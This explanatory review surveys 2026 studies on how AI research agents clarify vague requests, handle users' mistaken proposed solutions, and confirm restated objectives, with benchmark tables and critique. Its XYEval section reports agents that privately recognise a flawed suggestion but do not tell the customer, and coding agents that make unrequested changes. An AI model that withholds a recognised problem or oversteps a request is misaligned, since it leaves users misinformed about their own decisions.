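| Gemini | 39.41 | – | 45.27 |
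| OpenAI | 36.62 | 40.26 | 44.86 |
| Tavily | 39.42 | – | 42.14 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger research agents benefit more from clarification. But the OpenAI agent, which scored lowest without clarification, gained the most from it.

Report scores rose as the limit went from three turns to nine, then fell at twelve. The extra questions uncovered little new information and added noise to the conversation. A real user might well prefer fewer than nine turns, though, because the reward doesn't penalize taking up the user's time and a simulated user never gets bored.

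### How much of the gain comes from the test

The DeepResearch Bench results probably overstate how much IntentRL would help real users. Luo and colleagues removed details from each query, gave those details to the simulated user, and graded the reports by a standard written for the full query, so any clarifier that recovered the details would raise the score. When IntentRL worked from the original queries instead, the score rose only from 45.21 to 46.76. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to those queries already being thorough.

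The deep intents raise a more serious problem because they come from the rubrics used to grade the reports. When the simulated user reveals a deep intent, it in effect tells the agent what the grader will look for. Real users have no rubric, and they may want something different from what a benchmark's designers thought a good report should contain.

The way precision and recall are measured also favors IntentRL. It was trained to ask questions that an embedding model scored as close in meaning to the user's intents, and the simulated user uses the same model to decide whether a question is relevant. A clarifier that asked a sensible question in different words might get a dismissive reply.

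PDR-Bench is a fairer test. It pairs research tasks with profiles of real users, and Luo and colleagues used 50 of these pairs without removing anything from the tasks. The table shows how well the reports suited the users.

| Research agent | No questions | Built-in clarifier | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.73 | 4.59 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 6.52 | – | 7.06 |
| OpenAI | 5.29 | 5.99 | 6.10 |
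| Tavily | 6.62 | – | 7.21 |

IntentRL helped all four agents on PDR-Bench, so its benefits don't depend entirely on restoring deleted details. But it beat OpenAI's clarifier by only 0.11 points. Tell Me More, which found only 6% of the hidden intents on DeepResearch Bench, also improved all four agents on PDR-Bench and reached 6.00 with OpenAI's agent. The share of hidden intents a clarifier found on DeepResearch Bench was evidently a poor predictor of how well it would suit users on PDR-Bench.

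Qwen's own clarifier lowered the personalization score of its reports from 5.73 to 4.59, a bigger change than any of the gains in the table. Scores for logic and clarity also fell, which a misunderstood preference would not easily explain, so something else may have gone wrong in those runs. Either way, developers can't assume that asking questions is harmless.

### Checking what the user has already said

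Some questions are unnecessary because the user has answered them before. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (Yoon and Lee, 2026) describes G-STEER, a system that chooses at each step whether to *retrieve* notes from the user's earlier conversations, *ask* the user, or *stop* and write a more specific query for the research agent.

G-STEER keeps a list of facts about the user that might change the research, such as a budget or a preferred format. For each fact, it records whether it has an answer and whether that answer came from memory or the current conversation. Its training examples, like IntentRL's, come from graphs in which one answer can make another question relevant. G-STEER's examples also vary in what the memory contains, so the model learns to check memory first and ask only about what is missing.

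A second round of training rewards the model for covering important facts and subtracts a penalty for each action. The penalty is larger for asking than for retrieving, and repeating a question or combining several in one message adds further penalties. IntentRL has no comparable penalty for a good question, so its training doesn't encourage the model to stop asking early.

One user wanted a plan for building a personal brand on social media. Given the original request, the research agent looked up general advice for YouTube and Instagram, along with US rules on endorsements. G-STEER added to the request that the user preferred image carousels in the style of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and wanted to avoid giving medical advice. The agent then searched for Xiaohongshu's carousel formats and rules on health content.

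Yoon and Lee tested G-STEER on 45 task-and-user pairs from PDR-Bench. They compared it with CEP-Clarify+Rewrite, which they adapted from an earlier planning system, and with their own version of IntentRL. "Coverage" is the share of relevant facts about the user included in the final query, weighted by importance. The last two columns show how well the reports suited the user.

| Method | Questions | Memory searches | Coverage | OpenAI agent | OAgents |
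|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 0 | 0 | – | 3.70 | 5.05 |
| CEP-Clarify+Rewrite | 12.0 | 0 | 0.41 | 4.25 | 5.53 |
| IntentRL-style | 3.4 | 0 | 0.38 | 4.22 | 4.93 |
| G-STEER | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 4.35 | 5.70 |

G-STEER asked 4.09 questions on average, compared with 12.04 for CEP-Clarify+Rewrite, and its reports suited users slightly better. The reduction in questions is much more convincing than the difference in reports, which is based on one report per method for each of 45 pairs.

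G-STEER kept its lead over the IntentRL-style model when only the user was new and the memory started empty, with coverage of 0.49 against 0.43. When only the task was new, it fell slightly behind, and when both were new, the two were almost level. Each of these groups has only 10 to 12 pairs, so the differences are uncertain. This test shares a weakness with IntentRL's because the facts that count toward coverage also come from the benchmark's rubrics. All of its users were simulated.

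An agent with access to memory won't necessarily use it. An untrained model given the same three actions never searched the memory.

### Reasonable questions that yield nothing

An agent can ask a question that sounds sensible and learn nothing from it. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They removed details such as the time period, place or standard of comparison from each query, then gave the vaguer version to the model under test, which could ask one, two or three questions.

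A simulated user answered the agent's questions from the full query and replied "unknown" if the query didn't contain the answer. A separate model then rewrote the vague query using only these answers. Suppose the full query is about the best universities in Europe for a master's degree in AI, and the vague one is just about the best universities for AI. If the agent asks only about the region, the rewritten query can mention Europe but not master's degrees.

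A research agent called WebDancer ran each rewritten query. The score, out of 100, is the share of important facts it recovered from an answer it had earlier given to the full query. (A second run on the full query would probably miss some of those facts too, so 100 is not a realistic target.)

| Questions allowed | Lowest score among seven models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 19.4 |
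| One | 22.5 | 26.5 |
| Two | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Three | 26.2 | 28.3 |

Every model beat the score without clarification after asking one question, but 60–70% of those questions got the answer "unknown". Questions about place failed most often, with 75–87% yielding nothing. Even so, half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions were about place, compared with 14% of Kimi K2's. It is easy to ask "Which city?" out of habit because the question sounds relevant to almost any search.

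A real user could often name a city that their query left out, so the benchmark overstates how many questions would go unanswered. It may be more accurate about how many answers would matter, because a user who never thought to mention a place may not care about it.

Huang and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is getting useful information from the user, but their results only partly support this. When GPT-5.2 could ask three questions instead of one, the share of its conversations that produced no information fell from 62% to 19%, but its score barely changed, from 26.5 to 26.3. ERNIE 4.5 had the highest score with three questions even though 39% of its conversations produced no information. Some answers must have been much more useful than others, or the later steps must have used them poorly.

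ERNIE 4.5 also played the user, rewrote the queries and graded the results, so its lead deserves some caution. The size of the gains also depends on the grader. One question from GPT-5.2 raised the score by 7.0 points when ERNIE graded the results, but by only 2.1 and 2.4 points when GPT and Claude models did.

### Showing options instead of asking

All these methods ask people to describe what they want, which can be difficult before they have seen what is available. *DimSteer* (2026), a system for adjusting the style of AI-written text, draws on research suggesting that people often form preferences while comparing options. It also relies on the principle that recognizing something is easier than recalling it, which fits Bond and colleagues' finding that students recognized more objectives than they had listed.

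*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) applies the idea to decisions with several conflicting objectives. For example, dispatchers at Just Eat Takeaway.com, the food delivery company where Ceyhan works, have to balance speed against other goals. ParetoChat shows the user one possible solution at a time and lets them react in ordinary language, whereas software for such problems usually requires numerical weights. A language model translates each reaction into settings for the optimization software, which then finds another solution.

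In one conversation, the user wanted to balance the cost of deliveries against the time they took.

| Request | Cost | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Balance both objectives equally | €9,000 | 36 minutes |
| Get the time down to around 30 minutes | €25,000 | 34 minutes |
| That costs too much, so find something in between | €14,000 | 35 minutes |

The user never stated a weight, but their choices would narrow it down. If they chose the third solution, that would show they were willing to pay €5,000 to cut the time from 36 minutes to 35, but not another €11,000 to cut it to 34. A minute would therefore be worth between €5,000 and €11,000 to them.

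A research agent could do the same by showing the user car A and car B side by side and inferring from their choice how they trade cost against gasoline. This works best after a quick preliminary search, because the agent needs real options to show.

#### How well it finds what the user wants

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a simulated decision maker, a language model that received a score for each solution it saw but not the formula behind the scores, so it had to learn its preferences by looking at solutions. The comparison included two established methods. In the reference-point method, users set a target level for each objective. In NIMBUS, they say which objectives should improve and which may get worse.

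The number of requests was similar for all three methods, at about six to eight for ParetoChat and six to nine for the other two. Across the problems, the decision maker looked at an average of 5–7 solutions with ParetoChat, compared with 9–25 for the others. This difference exaggerates ParetoChat's speed because it returns one solution per request, while the other methods can return several.

Seeing fewer solutions sometimes meant missing the best one. When the score was a simple weighted sum of the objectives, ParetoChat found the best solution in 41 of 120 runs, close to the 42 for NIMBUS and 47 for the reference-point method. With a more complicated formula, where improvements mattered less as an objective approached its ideal level, ParetoChat found it in 29 runs, compared with 38 for NIMBUS and 56 for the reference-point method. Telling the decision maker to try at least 15 rounds raised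 ParetoChat's successes from 1 run in 30 to 9 on problems with three objectives and the simpler formula.

A system can also translate the user's words into the wrong settings. In a test on real dispatch data, a user asked ParetoChat to minimize delivery delay, then twice asked it to reduce the delay further and find the lowest possible value. Each time, the system gave delay a heavy weight but kept trading it off against the other objectives. It put delay strictly first only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", a technical term most people would not know. ParetoChat does show its settings, so an expert could spot the mistake.

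Showing options is also limited when the agent has the wrong list of objectives. ParetoChat helps users balance objectives that someone has already entered, and Ceyhan acknowledges that it does not systematically look for missing ones. A user who compares cars only on cost and gasoline may never mention safety. Showing complete descriptions of real cars could prompt them to mention it, especially if the agent asks why they rejected one.

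### The effort each method demands

The methods ask for quite different amounts of work.

| Method | What the user does | Typical amount |
|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | Answers questions, ideally one at a time | 9 turns |
| G-STEER | Answers questions that memory could not settle | 4 questions |
| Baidu benchmark | Gives short factual answers | 1–3 questions |
| ParetoChat | Reads a solution and says what to change | 6–8 requests |

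These counts give every question the same weight, however demanding it is. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that also depends on the question's content. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could look up the answer, the task doesn't need it, or the user is unlikely to know.

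If a judge gives the question "Do you care more about cost or emissions?" 18 out of 20 for readability and 9 out of 10 for value, it counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units of user effort. If "What does this car sell for?" is equally readable but gets 1 out of 10 for value because the agent could find the price itself, it counts as 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2 units. When human raters compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time.

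Zhang and colleagues then limited eight models to one to three questions in customer-service tasks. This reduced the burden on the user by 36–73%. The models kept 86–94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions, so the first few questions were evidently more useful than the rest.

Limiting the number of questions saved less in a research test, where simulated users held 2 to 20 clues and revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced the average score from 32.7 to 29.6 and lowered the cost only from 19.0 to 16.0. Some research questions need several answers from the user, so a fixed limit is a cruder rule than stopping when the next answer would no longer change the recommendation.

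The quality of the questions varied widely between models. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions, per unit of cost, as any of the other six models. Models that asked more questions did not reliably gain more from them. When each model reviewed its questions against a record of the user's earlier answers, the cost fell by another 13% in customer service, with little loss in score.

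All these measurements come from simulated users, who answer a ninth question as carefully as the first. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) studied 180 real people and found that questions can change how much work users do afterwards. Participants asked an AI assistant for help with everyday decisions such as buying a car or choosing an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions, such as delivery of the car within 30 days.

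People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, someone who has just told the assistant how they want to receive a car may not notice that it will arrive too late.

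The questions may not have caused all of this. Participants who answered them also received recommendations that matched their stated preferences, and the better match may have given them less reason to look closely. In ordinary use, some of the reduced checking could be justified if the answers are better. But such mistakes are hard to notice in any case. In a pilot study, only 6 of 21 people spotted the broken requirement. An agent that asks about preferences should therefore check its recommendation against every constraint the user has given, because the user may miss a violation.

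## When the user's proposed solution does not serve the goal

Clarifying questions help when the user has left something out. In the XY problem, the user has instead supplied a plausible detail that points the wrong way. They want to solve problem Y, believe that X will solve it, and ask only about X. (Some accounts, including xyproblem.info, swap the two letters.)

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks, "How do I install a louder stereo in my car?" because the engine is making a terrifying rattling noise. Asking about budget and speaker size would help an agent recommend a stereo, but a mechanic would still need to look at the engine.

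An agent may notice that it is guessing when a query is underspecified, because it has to choose among several readings. The stereo question has one clear reading and a correct answer, so it doesn't provide that cue. tkdodo.eu's *How can I ... ?* describes a similar call to technical support from someone whose internet is down. The caller asks how to configure their router's DHCP, which assigns network addresses to devices. Accurate instructions won't help if the router only needs restarting.

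### How XYEval adds bad advice

Wu and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a misleading suggestion to each. A task consists of an instruction, an environment such as a code repository, and a grader. They changed only the instruction:

new instruction = original instruction + misleading suggestion

For most of the benchmarks, a language model sees the task and the correct solution, then has to write a confident suggestion that starts with "I think" and would cause an agent that followed it to fail. For a bug in how the web framework Django handles usernames, the suggestion was that the login forms were at fault and the validators were "working as designed". The original task and the grader stay the same, so an agent that ignores the suggestion can still earn full marks.

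Real users often make suggestions like this. Of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 contained the reporter's diagnosis, proposed fix or pointer to the code. Wu and colleagues replaced these hints with the misleading suggestion so that the agent wouldn't receive two competing theories.

In τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, a language model plays the customer. People wrote the suggestions the customer makes, such as upgrading to business class to solve its problems. The simulated customer drops this idea if the agent advises against it.

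The measure of harm is the relative change in the score:

Δ = (score with the suggestion − original score) ÷ original score

For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 67.4% (60 of 89 tasks) to 36.0% (32 tasks). This relative drop of 46.7% was the largest for any model on a whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
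|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer service | −11.2% | −22.7% | −25.9% | −37.2% | −26.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | −16.1% | −20.5% | −10.9% | −9.2% | −10.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer software tasks | −16.2% | −16.5% | −30.8% | −20.3% | +2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −9.1% | −24.2% | −46.7% | −34.4% | −20.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | −8.7% | −15.9% | −11.2% | −11.6% | −6.3% |
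| MCP-Atlas | Combining facts from several tools | −6.0% | −20.6% | −26.2% | −18.0% | −17.8% |

MCP-Atlas is the closest of the six to a research agent's work, because the agent has to find sources and write an answer that covers a list of facts.

The one improvement came from Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 123 of 200 tasks without the suggestions and 126 with them. With the suggestions, it solved 11 tasks it had failed without them and failed 8 it had solved. Wu and colleagues think the suggestions prompted it to explore more, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

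They also report the drop on only the tasks a model had originally solved, which they say isolates the effect of bad advice. This probably overstates the effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.8 failed 24.9% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, but its total score fell by only 8.7%, so it must have solved many questions it had failed before. Bad advice is unlikely to have caused all of those gains, so some of the losses were probably due to chance too, and the drop on the whole benchmark is the safer figure.

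The table is less reliable for ranking the models. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it wrote itself, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a smaller drop than Gemini 3.5 Flash on five of the six benchmarks, but on four of those five it also ran at a higher reasoning setting.

Developers have released newer models since, and better reasoning alone may not make them resistant. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the prompt ended with the user's wrong answer and a reason for it. A model's resistance to these answers was only weakly related to how well it solved the problems on its own.

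Agents can recover from bad advice if something in the task contradicts it. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the suggestions exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%. The researchers credit the tests that the agents could run on their code, but an agent that ranks cars by fuel economy has no such test.

### Warnings and insistent customers

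Wu and colleagues tried two warnings in the agents' standing instructions. In the general one, they wrote that users may propose steps that don't address their underlying issue, and told the agent to identify the true goal and evaluate every suggestion. In the specific one, they quoted the bad suggestion and told the agent to ignore it. The table gives the change from the original score.

| Benchmark | Model | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
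|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.9% | −15.0% | −0.6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37.2% | −20.1% | −1.8% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26.5% | −7.3% | −6.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9% | −11.1% | +1.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −9.2% | −6.7% | −0.8% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −10.5% | −9.3% | −7.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −46.7% | −18.3% | −3.3% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −34.4% | −16.4% | −3.3% |
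| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −20.0% | +1.7% | +4.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.2% | +4.3% | +11.7% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −11.6% | −2.6% | +14.3% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −6.3% | +0.1% | +11.3% |

(The paper also states that it did not test the warnings on Gemini 3.7 Flash with SWE-bench Verified, so the figures in that row are doubtful.)

The general warning reduced the drop in 11 of the 12 rows, but it did little for bug fixing. Nobody could use the specific warning in practice, because it requires knowing which advice is bad, but it helps confirm that the suggestions caused most of the drop. On Humanity's Last Exam, the specific warning also gave the models a clue, because ruling out one approach narrows the options.

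Every suggestion in XYEval is wrong, so an agent could ignore all user advice without lowering its score. The general warning might also make agents dismiss good suggestions, and these scores would not measure that effect.

Another test on τ²-bench used "pedantic" customers, who gave up the bad idea only after the agent fully explained why it wouldn't help. Some agents had instructions to expect this and to explain their reasoning politely without giving in. These are the average changes for the three Gemini models.

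| Type of customer service | Ordinary customer | Pedantic customer | Pedantic customer, agent prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | −50.3% | −52.7% | −23.5% |
| Retail | −29.5% | −29.8% | −10.1% |
| Telecom | −11.6% | −14.4% | −8.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents do worse with pedantic customers, but the difference is small. The largest change for any one model was 4.8 percentage points, or two of the 50 airline tasks. The instruction made much more difference than the customer's persistence.

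### Noticing a flaw without mentioning it

On τ²-bench, the researchers could compare an agent's private reasoning with what it told the customer. A language model judged that agents recognized the problem with the suggestion in about 92% of conversations. When they recognized it, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to tell the ordinary customer 23.0% of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 30.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33.8%. By these figures, agents noticed a flaw without mentioning it roughly three times as often as they missed one.

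They voiced disagreement more often when customers pressed them. The share of unspoken disagreement fell to between 14.5% and 26.2% with pedantic customers, and to about 10% or less with the added instruction. This suggests that developers can reduce it fairly easily.

The 92% is probably too high for an agent doing open-ended research. The airline and shop have written policies that often rule out the customer's idea, and the test uses only six bad ideas. Wu and colleagues found that agents that went along with a bad suggestion had most often accepted it as fact without examining it. This accounted for 53.5% of such cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.3% with GPT 5.5.

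Agents sometimes even mistook the user's idea for their own. After a user blamed a function for a bug, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that its "gut feeling" pointed to the same function. Agents that failed to fix a bug tended to accept the user's bad suggestion early. A research agent should therefore examine the user's proposed solution before it plans any searches, while it can still tell which ideas came from the user.

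### Tests that hide the goal

XYEval leaves the real task in the prompt. Its version of the stereo question would be "My engine is rattling. I think a louder stereo would fix it." It therefore measures whether agents resist bad advice more than whether they can recover an unstated goal.

*XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) introduces a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 that comes closer to the original problem. In its questions, users ask only for help with the mistaken approach. For example, someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes asks how to thicken it, but it slides because the cupcakes are still warm.

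PyTorchKR's *XYBench* (2026) has 8,115 questions, including some from the programming site Stack Overflow. On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models included a solution to the real goal in 59–71% of their answers, but made it the focus of only 35–41%. The top-scoring human answers focused on the real goal 55% of the time. Given two finished answers, the models picked the one focused on the goal 71–84% of the time, so they were better at recognizing a good answer than at writing one. Adding a line asking the models to correct any misunderstanding raised the share of misconceptions they identified by 10–22 percentage points, but barely changed the focus of their answers.

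Doctors' replies to patients provide another test. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. In each case, a doctor had corrected an assumption in the question and answered a different question. In an example modeled on these, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has a red, injured toe and asks how to remove a splinter. She urgently needs someone to examine the toe, because people with diabetes can develop serious foot infections.

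On 100 of the questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption 88% of the time but still gave the advice the patient had requested 73% of the time. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%. Even when the researchers listed the false assumptions in the prompt, GPT-5 still gave the requested advice in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%.

The correction can also get lost in a long answer. Physicians reviewed ten responses in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

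*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognize the real problem in 223 professional tasks that invite the wrong analysis. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline. Models tended to calculate what the company was worth without asking why the buyer was in such a hurry. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the essential requirements on only 27.9% of tasks. When models missed an essential requirement, they still met about half of the non-essential ones, so their reports could look competent. The 27.9% is not a success rate for the XY problem, because the tasks don't always include a mistaken proposal from the user and a model fails if it misses a single essential requirement.

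### How to raise the mismatch

An agent that suspects an XY problem can do in writing what Freeman and colleagues' experts did when they reframed a question. The message needs four things:

1. The goal the agent thinks the user has.
2. Evidence that X doesn't serve that goal.
3. An alternative, Y, that serves it better.
4. A clear choice between the two.

For the car question, the agent might write:

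> Car A is the most fuel-efficient car I found under $15,000, but car B would cost about $1,000 less over 50,000 miles. Car A saves $1,500 on fuel and $500 on repairs but loses $3,000 more in resale value. Car B is the better choice if you're hoping to spend less on driving, and car A is still better if you care more about using less fuel. Which matters more to you?

Stating the goal as a guess lets the user correct it. The figures let them check the argument and matter more than a general warning that fuel economy isn't everything. The τ²-bench results suggest that the agent should say all this even if the user sounds sure of their plan, and the XYBench and medical results suggest putting it at the start of the report. These studies support separate parts of the message, but none tested all four parts together.

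If the two goals need different research, the agent should suggest its alternative before the long run begins. A quick search is often enough to make the case for it. If the agent can't tell what the user is trying to achieve, it has no alternative to offer yet and should ask what prompted the question. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent pauses like this to offer the user a choice of workflows.

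Agents don't do this reliably. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask coding agents ten times in a row to refactor a program, or tidy its code without changing what it does. The programs were already fairly clean, and most of the improvement came in the first round. Yet the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and sometimes resumed editing after saying no more changes were needed. When they did stop, they asked the developer for a concrete goal 60.6% of the time.

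The agent can usually answer the literal question as well. For example, it can include a fuel economy table with a recommendation for car B. But if the answer could cause harm, as instructions for digging a splinter out of a diabetic patient's infected toe might, the agent should leave it out and explain the danger.

### When to do what the user asked

The user may have a good reason for X that the agent doesn't know about. For instance, a relative might have agreed to buy car A from them later for $9,000, which would reduce its net cost to $12,000 and make it cheaper than car B.

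Software developers often have reasons like this. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to AI agents that had criticized their code. In 112 discussions, the developer said that the code was intentional. Of these, 64 were about circumstances specific to the project, 37 were about behavior the developer expected, and 11 were about preference. In another 67, the agent's suggestion was wrong, and in 78 the developer accepted the suggestion. These counts may understate how often the agents were right, since a developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying. Some developers may also have been defending a mistake. But an agent that had silently "fixed" the code in those 112 cases would have overridden a deliberate decision.

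*Wink* (2026), a study of errors by coding agents, counts both ignoring explicit instructions and making unrequested changes as misbehavior. By that standard, an agent that replaces the user's proposed solution without asking has made a mistake, even if the replacement is better. Users also notice when an agent does something they didn't request. In one *SWE-chat* session, a user asked an agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

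The benchmarks that hide the goal give little guidance on how often models should intervene. *MedRedFlag* contains only questions that a doctor chose to redirect, so it doesn't measure how often models redirect people who asked the right question, as Sambara and colleagues acknowledge. They add that doubting patients' reports can undermine their autonomy and trust.

If the user still wants X after hearing the evidence, the agent should normally provide it. τ²-bench sometimes scores this as a failure. In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to change the color of some T-shirts in an order, then decided that canceling the order would solve everything. The agent canceled it and arranged a refund of $2,772.44. Its real mistake was not telling the customer that the color could still be changed. If the customer had known this and still wanted to cancel, an actual shop would have had no reason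 to refuse.

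## Confirming the restated objective and answering the original question

A research agent that has written down an objective, such as "spend as little as possible on driving over the next 50,000 miles", can act on it without telling the user, state it and carry on, wait for the user's approval, or answer both the literal question and the restated one.

### Four ways to use a restatement

| Choice | What the user has to do | If the restatement is wrong |
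|---|---|---|
| Act on it silently | Nothing | The user may never learn why the answer doesn't suit them |
| State it and proceed | Read a sentence | The user can object, but may have to wait for another run |
| Seek approval first | Reply before the run starts | The user can correct it before the agent wastes any time |
| Answer both questions | Read a longer report | The user still has an answer to what they asked |

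The car example gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Suppose the agent assumes the user wants to save money, but there is a 10% chance they want to reduce emissions instead. If nobody notices the mistake, the user buys car B and loses the equivalent of $3,000, as before. If the user notices, they lose at most 30 minutes on another run, worth $15 at $30 an hour.

Suppose also that users catch the mistake 20% of the time if the agent keeps its assumption to itself, and 80% of the time with any of the other three choices. Replying to a request for approval takes one minute, and reading a second answer takes two. (All these figures are invented.)

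| Choice | Unnoticed mistakes | Repeated runs | Replying or extra reading | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on it silently | $240 | $0.30 | $0 | $240.30 |
| State it and proceed | $60 | $1.20 | $0 | $61.20 |
| Seek approval first | $60 | $0 | $0.50 | $60.50 |
| Answer both questions | $60 | $0 | $1.00 | $61.00 |

Acting silently is about four times as bad as any of the other three options, which are almost equal. Showing the user the assumption matters much more than how the agent shows it.

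The main concern is the assumption that users catch 80% of mistakes. Lam and colleagues found people quick to confirm suggested goals, and if users approved restatements so casually that they caught only half the mistakes, seeking approval would cost $150.50. The assumption that users reply within one minute may also be optimistic. Someone who types a question and goes to lunch will be annoyed to return and find the agent still waiting for an answer.

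A sensible default is for the agent to post the objective at the start and begin work without waiting for approval, so that a user who is watching can object early. Waiting for approval makes sense when a wasted run would be long or expensive, and answering both the original question and the restated one works well when the same research covers both. The agent can leave the objective unstated if every plausible objective leads to the same answer. No study has compared all four choices. The finding that reports with stated assumptions lost more quality came from agents that chose when to state an assumption.

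### A reply to the car question

A good reply can combine two of these choices, by answering the literal question and stating the assumption behind any further advice. For example:

> Car A is the most fuel-efficient used car I found for under $15,000, at 50 mpg. I've assumed that you want to spend as little as possible on driving over the next 50,000 miles. If so, I'd buy car B. It gets only 35 mpg, but it would cost you about $13,000 after you resell it, compared with $14,000 for car A. Car A would be the better choice if you expect gasoline to average more than about $5.83 a gallon (I've assumed $3.50), if you could resell car A for more than $8,000 (I've assumed $7,000), or if you'd pay $1,000 to burn about 430 fewer gallons of gasoline. I haven't compared insurance, safety or comfort. I can redo the comparison if one of those matters to you or I've misread what you're after.

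Someone settling a bet can stop after the first paragraph. The second puts the assumption next to the recommendation that depends on it, so a reader can't easily adopt the recommendation without seeing the assumption.

The list gives the user something concrete to disagree with. Someone who pays $6 a gallon for gasoline will see at once that the advice doesn't apply to them, even if they have never thought about their "objective". Their reaction to the third condition shows whether they care about emissions, without requiring them to rate two goals in the abstract.

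People recognize a missing objective more easily than they recall one, so the last paragraph names what the agent left out. "Let me know if you have any questions" would be a weaker invitation because it doesn't hint at what might be wrong.

### Approving the plan before a run

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tried out user approval with MyScholarQA, a research agent for scientific papers. The user picks papers that reflect their interests, and a language model uses those papers to write a profile of the user. When the user asks a question, the agent proposes a list of actions, such as "find trivia QA papers" or "add section on metrics", some based on the profile and others only on the question. The user can edit any action or switch it off before the run starts.

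The agent then uses the approved actions to write several search terms, where the system it was built on wrote just one. It also follows them when it writes the report, and highlights the relevant passages in a different color for each action.

The researchers held 90-minute interviews with 21 computer scientists who already used research agents. Participants were satisfied with 73% of the items they rated, which included profile statements, proposed actions, and how the reports carried out those actions. The study had no control group, so the 73% doesn't show that approval made the reports better. In an earlier trial, all five participants preferred the personalized reports to ones from the original system.

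Of the actions participants disliked, 43.8% were so specific that they would have left out useful information, and 23.6% strayed too far from the question. A separate test with simulated users suggests that an agent that knows a lot about a user can read too much into a request. Actions based on the user's profile conflicted with the question 16–28% of the time, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 7–11% for actions based on the question alone.

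Balepur and colleagues also asked four language models to predict which outputs participants would like. None did better than always guessing the more common answer, so an agent can't reliably approve its own plan on the user's behalf.

The extra effort didn't put people off. Users surveyed before the interviews disliked clarifying questions because they had to explain their needs again for every query, but they were willing to do some work up front to avoid a poor report. Several participants wanted more control, such as being able to add their own actions, though one wanted to be able to turn the proposals off.

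However, an approval can be misleading. One participant avoided the more complex actions until the agent seemed to have "understood the basics", so their choices partly reflected what they thought the agent could do. Others saw no highlighted text for an action and concluded that no such research existed, when the agent might have missed it.

A user can also approve a list of actions without approving the objective behind it, since a plan to compare fuel economy looks right to anyone who asked for that comparison. A plan should therefore start with the objective and show how each action serves it.

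### Asking and correcting during a run

IDRBench, a January 2026 benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tests what happens when an agent can ask for feedback as it works. They shortened detailed research questions by 10% to 90% and paired each with a report written for the original question. The agent could consult a simulated user once while planning, up to three times during the research and once before writing. At each point, one part of the agent decided whether interrupting was worthwhile, and another wrote one or two questions.

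The score averages five measures, most of which compare the agent's report with the paired one. Feedback raised the score by an average of 6.39 points across seven models. In a smaller test with 30 tasks, the researchers allowed questions at only one stage.

| Model | No questions | Planning only | Research only | Writing only | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.71 | 75.78 | 75.27 | 74.26 | 78.39 |
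| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.49 | 62.31 | 57.69 | 55.18 | 63.23 |

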